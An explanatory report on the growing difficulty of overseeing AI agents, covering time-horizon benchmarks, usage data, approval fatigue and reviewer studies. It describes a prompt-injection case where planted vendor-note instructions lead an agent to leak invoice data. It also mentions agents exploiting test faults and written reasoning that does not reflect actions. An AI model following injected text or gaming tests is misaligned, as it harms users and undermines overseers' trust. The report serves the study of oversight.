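# Why AI systems that act in more places, for longer and with stronger tools are harder to oversee

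## What overseeing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools. For example, an agent restocking a warehouse can check the stock, compare suppliers, and write and send the orders, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Companies use agents to write software, handle expense claims, answer customers and buy goods, and now let agents work alone for longer than before. Oversight means that people can see and understand what an agent does, and can change or stop it in time. This gets harder as agents act in more places, run for longer between human checks and use more powerful tools.

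### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, the same kind of model that powers chatbots. The model only reads and writes text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The model writes a request for an action, such as searching the stock database for hinges. The harness carries out the search and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then uses that result to write its next request, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or the agent stops to ask a person something. A tool call is one of these actions, such as running code, sending a message or making a payment.

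Suppose a company that makes kitchen equipment uses an agent to buy parts. A buyer tells it to keep the factory supplied with hinges, motors and steel sheet for the coming month, within budget. Nobody has written down the steps, so the agent chooses each one based on what it has found so far. Its first tool call reads the stock database. It finds that hinges are low, so it fetches the usual supplier's price list. The price has gone up, so it asks a different supplier for a quote before filling in an order form.

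Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe giving a job to an AI agent as delegating discretion, because the buyer also hands over the judgement about how to do it. An agent can misread the goal, plan badly for a goal it read correctly, or carry out a good plan badly. An engineer can inspect a fixed script once, before it runs, but an agent works out its steps as it goes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, therefore conclude that testing before release cannot be enough and that people have to judge an agent's steps while it works.

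People can control such a system at several points. In *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into the model, the harness, the tools and the environment (the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach). The kitchen company could add a rule to the harness requiring a person to confirm every large order. It could also remove the tool that sends orders, so that the agent could only draft them.

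### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, defines human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Monitoring, evaluation and the ability to intervene can each fail separately.

Overseers first need to see how an agent reached its result, as well as the result itself. Passi and Singh watched a biology laboratory test agents on routine analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team found the error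 only when it reviewed how the agent had worked. Similarly, a purchase order for hinges looks the same whether the quantity came from the production schedule or from the wrong column of a spreadsheet.

To understand what an agent is doing, an overseer has to know both the system and the work. A full log is of little use to a buyer who cannot tell which lines matter. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for that knowledge because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions.

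The overseer must also be able to intervene in time, by pausing the agent, redirecting it, undoing its work or shutting it down. A pause button helps only if the overseer can tell when to press it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes what automatic interventions require. A kill-switch triggered by certain events works only if somebody foresaw those events. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once a supplier has accepted a contract.

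Finally, the overseer needs the authority and means to act. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. It set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Even people with formal authority to overrule a system sometimes hold back because they fear its recommendation will turn out to have been right.

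Researchers differ on what effective oversight requires. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two concern the state of the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains them as not being exhausted or drunk, and wanting to do the job properly. Passi and Singh list knowledge, observation, control and intervention, and emphasise what the makers of agents and the organisations using them provide. This emphasis seems more useful for agents, because even an alert and conscientious overseer cannot consult a log if nobody kept one.

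### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People in the field describe the overseer's position in relation to a loop. Mitchell and colleagues trace this vocabulary to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises force, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the system. With these mixed origins, "human in the loop" now means several things.

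*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without them, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can step in to prevent, change or override what it does. If the kitchen company's orders wait until the buyer clicks "approve", the buyer is in the loop. If orders go out at noon unless the buyer objects, the buyer is on the loop. A well-known scale of automation puts these two arrangements at adjacent levels, but when the buyer is off sick, no orders go out under the first and all of them go out under the second.

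People are out of the loop for a given action when nobody can stop it before it takes effect. A buyer who reads the agent's log each morning is out of the loop for last night's orders but can still change the settings for tonight's.

An approval gate, a point where the agent must wait for a person to allow an action, is only as good as the attention that person gives it. Baum and Laux argue that oversight proper is always a role on the loop, because someone who must click for the process to continue has become part of the process. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes the more usual view in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which treats approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions as a main form of oversight. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "oversight". Both accept that approving everything without looking protects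 nobody, and the IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond.

### Before, during and after a run

Oversight also differs by when it happens. Before the agent starts, the company can steer it by setting a budget, listing approved suppliers, blocking certain tools and explaining the task. During the work, someone can monitor the agent in real time and interrupt it if necessary. Afterwards, an auditor can reconstruct what happened from the outputs and records.

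The EDPS considers the real-time stage the most consequential because a person can still act before the output takes effect. On Baum and Laux's account, if the agent writes a batch of orders at midnight and the company holds them for review at eight, the review still counts as real-time oversight with a delay, since the buyer can stop each order before any supplier receives it. If the orders had gone out at midnight, the same review would be an audit, which could only improve the next batch.

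Steering does not require a person to keep up with the agent's speed, and Baum and Laux suggest that it may remain workable where watching does not. But it requires foresight. Sparse instructions leave the agent to fill the gaps with its own assumptions, while exhaustive ones take the buyer about as much work as writing the orders. Anthropic's coding product offers a compromise called Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves the agent's whole plan instead of each step. This reduces interruptions, but the agent may depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated plans as a reliable guide to the agent's later actions, and count this among the shortcuts that weaken oversight.

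### Three pressures on oversight

At first the kitchen company's agent drafts one order at a time for approval. One afternoon it misreads the database, records far fewer motors than the company has, and drafts an order for more. The buyer, who saw a full shelf of motors that morning, deletes the draft and loses a few minutes.

Next the company lets the agent work overnight, still only drafting. This is an unattended run, the stretch of work an agent does between human checks. By morning the agent has used the wrong motor count to work out the quantities of wiring, switches and packaging, which depend on the number of motors. The IMDA gives a similar warning about supply chains, in which one invented inventory figure leads to reordering too much or too little. Because the drafts all agree with one another, comparing them doesn't reveal the error, and the buyer has to trace it back to one database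 reading from the evening before. The company hasn't spent any money, but the long run has made the error harder to understand and delayed a correction that would have taken seconds the evening before.

Then the company gives the agent a tool that sends orders and pays deposits. The same model makes the same mistake, but by breakfast suppliers have accepted the orders. Some of these are now irreversible actions, meaning that nobody can undo their effects at reasonable cost. Stronger tools leave less time in which stopping the agent still helps, and they increase the damage that can follow from a single tool call the overseer misses. The IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how far it decides for itself how to proceed. A company can change one without the other. For example, it might let an agent run all night if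 the agent can only read files, or give it a payment tool and require approval for every payment.

Finally, the company has the agent order from suppliers in ten countries. Deployment reach is the number and variety of countries, languages, organisations and settings in which one system acts. Greater reach first makes it harder to see what the agent has done. Confirmations arrive in languages the buyer does not read, cancellation terms differ, and part of the record sits in the suppliers' own systems, which the company cannot access. Reach also limits the buyer's authority, because the buyer can revoke the agent's password immediately but cannot order a foreign factory to stop making motors. The original misreading can now spread overnight and lead to contracts in ten countries, which somebody must find and undo.

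In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Gardhouse and colleagues use the episode to show how agents fail. Claude found suppliers and spotted demand for speciality drinks, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and kept granting discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version with better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal the same system lost money, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Two offices are limited evidence and the sums were trivial, but in this case good results in one office were a poor guide to how the system would do in the other.

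### Who oversees, and what each can see

The user, here the buyer, is closest to the work and sees what the product shows, such as a plan, a progress report or a request for approval. Users have their own jobs to do, so they run the agent and supervise it at the same time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, the researchers expect a wider range of people to do this sort of supervision on tasks that are not especially critical. Passi and Singh warn that users can end up taking the blame for failures that others helped cause.

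The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, in this case the kitchen company. It sets the agent's permissions, decides whether anyone has time to check, and can keep logs across all its buyers. It knows its own business but may know much less about the agent, particularly one it rents. The IMDA notes that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe, including what information they rely on and how they store data.

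The developer is the company that builds the model. Often another firm turns the model into a finished product before it reaches the deployer. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute lists four things that overseers can examine: the model's internal computations, the reasoning it writes out, its external actions, and the messages that pass between agents. Only a party with access to the model itself can examine its internal computations, and for a commercial model that is usually the developer alone. But the developer does not see the setting in which the model is used. It does not know that the motor shelf is full, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a deployer has connected the model to particular tools in a particular place.

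Regulators are furthest from an agent's work. They can set duties, such as the EU's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and they can ask for documents, test results and incident reports. But they see an agent's continuous work only from time to time, so they would normally hear about the surplus motors only if somebody reported them.

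## How long agents work alone, what their tools can do and where they are used

How long an agent can work without help differs from how long people let it, and different organisations measure the two. The first is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The main source is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI systems, updates as it tests new models. A two-hour horizon means that the task would take a person two hours, not that the agent runs for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The best evidence on how long people let agents work comes from the usage records of Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell agents and use them in their own research.

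### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an agent six separate times on each task, and software scores the results. Agents sometimes gain points by exploiting a fault in the test, so reviewers look for such runs and rescore them.

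From these results METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the agent's chance of success. The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The agent would then succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be only one hour. Which horizon matters depends on how reliable the agent has to be. The kitchen company would hardly send out purchase orders that were right half the time.

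A 50% horizon also averages over tasks of very unequal difficulty. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who knew only that a task fell in this range could not tell whether GPT-5 would succeed at it always, sometimes or never.

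METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most work. Nearly all involve software, and each comes with full instructions and a result that a program can check. The people METR times are new to the project, as a new hire or a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew it would often need less time.

### How fast horizons are growing

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

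| Models released | Doubling time with 170 tasks | Doubling time with 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has sped up on both the old and new sets of tasks, but the estimates also depend on which tasks are used. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, mostly because it changed the tasks.

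The estimates are least reliable for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

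In November 2026, METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This doubling time, about 110 days, is within the range of METR's earlier estimates for recent models.

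The update also added open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a program can mark, but this is harder when success is vague or slow to appear. Work that is hard to mark in training is often hard for a supervisor to check too.

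Outsiders have tested METR's statistics. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models. Equal steps along the trend therefore do not represent equal gains in ability. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

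### How long people let agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of records. One comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own products on Claude. The API records cover far more kinds of use, but Anthropic sees each tool call separately and cannot reliably group the calls into sessions. The researchers could not read the records because of privacy rules, so Claude classified them.

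Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from the moment Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That cutoff then fell slightly as new users arrived and people returned to work after the holidays. Turn length is only a rough guide to how long Claude runs unattended, since the user may be watching the whole time.

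The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concludes that better models cannot fully explain it, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements probably contributed. It also infers that models can handle more independence than people give them. Part of its evidence is that, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

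Anthropic is less convincing when it contrasts its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours. It warns that the two are not directly comparable. Besides the difference in setting, the 42 minutes are elapsed time, while the five hours are how long the work would take a person, so there would be no gap if an agent did five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

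### How users supervise as they gain experience

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, though they can also switch on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

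These findings are compatible, because a new user who approves each step has little reason to interrupt. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and approving every action has its own problem, since people tire of it. But the figures count only the interruptions that happened, not the times a user should have interrupted and did not. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which would need more correction anyway.

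In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had got enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Claude stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches. These pauses help only if they come at the right moments, and the study did not establish whether they did.

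In the API records, people were less involved in more complex work. Claude judged that a person had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic checked by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. Some involvement may also go uncounted, because customers may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

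The approval figures predate a change to Claude Code's default settings. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that on most plans an automated check would review actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. A user who keeps the default settings will therefore approve far fewer actions by hand than the beginners in the February study did.

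### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published similar records from its own research organisation, where people use agents much more heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures running time and adds up agents that work in parallel, including those that other agents start, so it does not mean that one agent does three people's work. At 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, a researcher who wanted to watch all of it would have to follow about three agents at once, all day.

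For the same report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents wrote code, gave technical help and monitored experiments, but high-level planning made up a tiny part of their output.

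In November OpenAI followed this with a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). Agents now finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any intervention, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. A manager could reasonably leave an agent alone to check training runs but would need to supervise it closely on complex inference code, though both jobs might take a person three hours.

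### Why horizons in real work are so much shorter

OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, which seems odd if the best models can finish a week's work on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability from the research group Epoch AI, into a METR-style horizon at 80% success. For the same models, this horizon is 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

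The gap is even wider with the best model available on 1 September. The conversion gives 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure. That implies a real-work horizon at OpenAI of about 12 minutes.

The exact ratio deserves little weight. The 26.7 hours were extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR, and fall in the range where METR considered its own test unreliable. Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. OpenAI's 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, and the gap between that and a working week is around fifteenfold. People also don't always intervene because the AI needs help. Anthropic's users sometimes interrupted because they had changed their minds. Naam also considers the objections that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others and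 that some real tasks may be impossible.

But METR's own findings suggest that there would be some gap. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in METR's original study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the longer tasks, the half closer to real engineering work. METR later found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it. Hong (2026) reports a similar result in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own daily business. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two that lead its index.

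For planning supervision, the real-work figures better indicate how often an agent will need help, while the benchmark figures better indicate how far it could get if nobody checked on it. A model that can carry out a week of well-specified work can also misread the stock database and spend a week competently placing orders based on that mistake.

### What agents' tools can do

The kitchen company's agent became more dangerous when it gained a tool that could send orders, and tools that take actions now account for a larger share of agents' tool use in general. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Some tools only read or analyse information, while others, which the study calls action tools, change something outside the model, for instance by editing a file or sending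 an email. Action tools accounted for 27% of use in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. The study covers public tools, so it misses the private connections that companies build to their own ordering or payment systems.

Most of these changes are easy to reverse. In Anthropic's API sample, Claude classed only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. About 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. These figures are reassuring about the typical action, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 tool calls, and the percentage doesn't measure how much harm each one could do.

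Anthropic also had Claude rate tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most groups scored low on risk, and few scored high on both. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Hiding code in ordinary-looking software to steal access keys scored highest for risk, at 6.0, and scored 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests. It also cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place, because a developer that sees only the tool call may not know whether it had any effect in the world.

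The sample counts actions rather than agents or companies, so a coding agent that edits the same files hundreds of times weighs far more than an agent that makes one large payment. Anthropic's data also ends in early 2026 and covers only its own models, so the mix of actions elsewhere may be riskier or safer.

### Where people use agents

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most. This limits how far the findings on supervision apply to other fields. A programmer can run an agent's code to see whether it works, but a lawyer or a doctor may need almost as much effort to check an answer as to produce it.

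Agents have spread quickly in software development. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the proportion of projects that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

Figures by country mostly describe AI use in general. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic attributed 21.6% of the use of its Claude app to the United States, 7.2% to India and 3.7% to Brazil. Per working-age person, Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as the world average, and India about a quarter as much. Those figures are over a year old and cover chatbot conversations more than the work of agents, but they show that a single model can spread widely while its use stays concentrated in a few places.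 A developer that learns mainly from its heaviest users will have far less evidence about how the system behaves everywhere else.

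## Why people cannot review everything agents do

Suppose the kitchen company now runs ten agents, and each makes 600 tool calls an hour, for a total of 6,000. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds for each call can check 120 an hour, or 2% of the total. Checking every call would take 50 reviewers working without a break, which would leave the company little reason to use agents.

The company could instead have one reviewer check a random 2%. If a reviewer checks a fraction f of all actions, and k of the actions are harmful, the chance that the sample contains at least one harmful action is

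1 − (1 − f)^k

If reviewers sample each action independently with probability f, they miss all k harmful actions with probability (1 − f)^k. When f is 2%, they have a 2% chance of sampling a single harmful action. If there are 50 harmful actions, they have a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of sampling at least one.

Sampling therefore works best on faults that repeat. If an agent misreads the same database column in 50 orders, a reviewer who finds one bad order can trace the rest, and two more reviewers would raise the chance of finding one to about 95%. Fifty unrelated faults are much harder to catch, because a single reviewer can expect to see only one of them, and finding it doesn't help locate the other 49. For a single disastrous action, such as a large payment to a fraudster, the chance of catching it equals the fraction of actions reviewed, so the company would have to review 95%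 of them to have a 95% chance. Even then, the review would come too late unless the payment was held until it was done.

### How much a single review is worth

The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every harmful action they look at. If they recognise each one with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^k, and d has been well below 1 in experiments.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny an agent's requests. In their leading example, an agent that reconciles supplier invoices has instructions to send the auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary,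 so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
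| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged as a summary linked to evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The 30-second assumption falls within this range. At these speeds, one reviewer could check between 1.6% and 3.7% of the company's 6,000 actions. More information made people better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, but even the best group approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones. Half of the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one unsafe request a month.

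Anthropic got a much worse result when danger was rare. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure, because it uses this result to argue for replacing most approvals with its own automated check. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. If d were 13.6%, the kitchen company's chance of catching at least one of 50 harmful actions would fall from 64% to about 13%.

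### How attention fades

Psychologists have studied this sort of failure since the Second World War, when Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they watched, as *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts. His laboratory studies, published from 1948, found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically sets in within the first 20 to 35 minutes of a task, and half of it occurs in the first 15.

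*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on why people miss more targets the longer they watch, and the cause is still in dispute. People may become worse at telling a target from everything else, or they may see just as well but want more evidence before they report anything. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline is due to people wanting more evidence, and that this comes from motivation and effort. If so, reviewers may need a good reason to report problems as much as they need rest.

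Radar is an imperfect comparison because an operator who misses a target does nothing, whereas someone facing an approval prompt has to click either way. But Anthropic's testers showed a similar decline, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may be because the testers who got through 50 prompts were hastier from the start.

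Approval fatigue is when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of fatigue on its own because most of the commands are harmless. Stronger evidence is that 62% of users have either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

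*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often auto-approval does harm.

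In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly described giving up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to get on with the work, so a developer who reads a high approval rate as growing trust could be badly wrong.

### Checking without finding the fault

Reviewers also miss errors for reasons other than fatigue. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two, and contained a defect that the tests did not detect in the other two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

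Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 65 cases they did some checking beyond the required tests, but much of it could not have exposed the defect. For example, one task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example, or asking the agent to check its work, would probably show nothing wrong. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they did not see what it meant.

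Participants were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed. A visible failure made them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the latter group, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, people overseeing a mostly reliable agent will tend to be less careful when it fails, because almost every failure will follow a run of successes.

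### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper version of this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues put it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skill and their awareness of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared to step in at critical moments.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more than its user can absorb, so the user takes shortcuts, such as trusting fluent writing. The agent also does the work that used to keep the user's judgement sharp, and newcomers may never develop that judgement. The user becomes worse at spotting errors and relies on the shortcuts even more.

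They add that poor oversight could also affect the agents. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve their actions. If tired users approve confident summaries without checking them, and developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. Developers can cause this without intending to if they don't measure whether users checked the work before approving it.

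*Looks Fine to Me* supports the claim that skill matters. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so practice at supervising agents might not make up for a loss of programming skill. The evidence that using agents causes such a loss is weaker. It includes people's own accounts of getting rusty and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from supervising an agent for a year. The feedback loop is a reasoned prediction, and nobody has yet observed the whole of it.

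Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives the user something to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. They also doubt that there will be time to adapt, because agents are changing so fast. But people can improve quickly when they learn what they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. People seldom get such prompt feedback in ordinary work.

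In response to the objection that better-aligned models will make close oversight unnecessary, Mitchell and colleagues argue that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training on human preferences alone cannot produce such models if the people giving the feedback have stopped looking carefully.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Passi and Singh's fieldwork with the team at the fruit-fly laboratory shows how different the difficulties are before, during and after a run.

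Reviewing agents' work afterwards is difficult mainly because there is so much to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, and a reader might still not learn why the system chose one tool over another or changed its approach. Yet without a record of the agent's work, nobody in the laboratory would have discovered that it had used one fly to represent the whole group.

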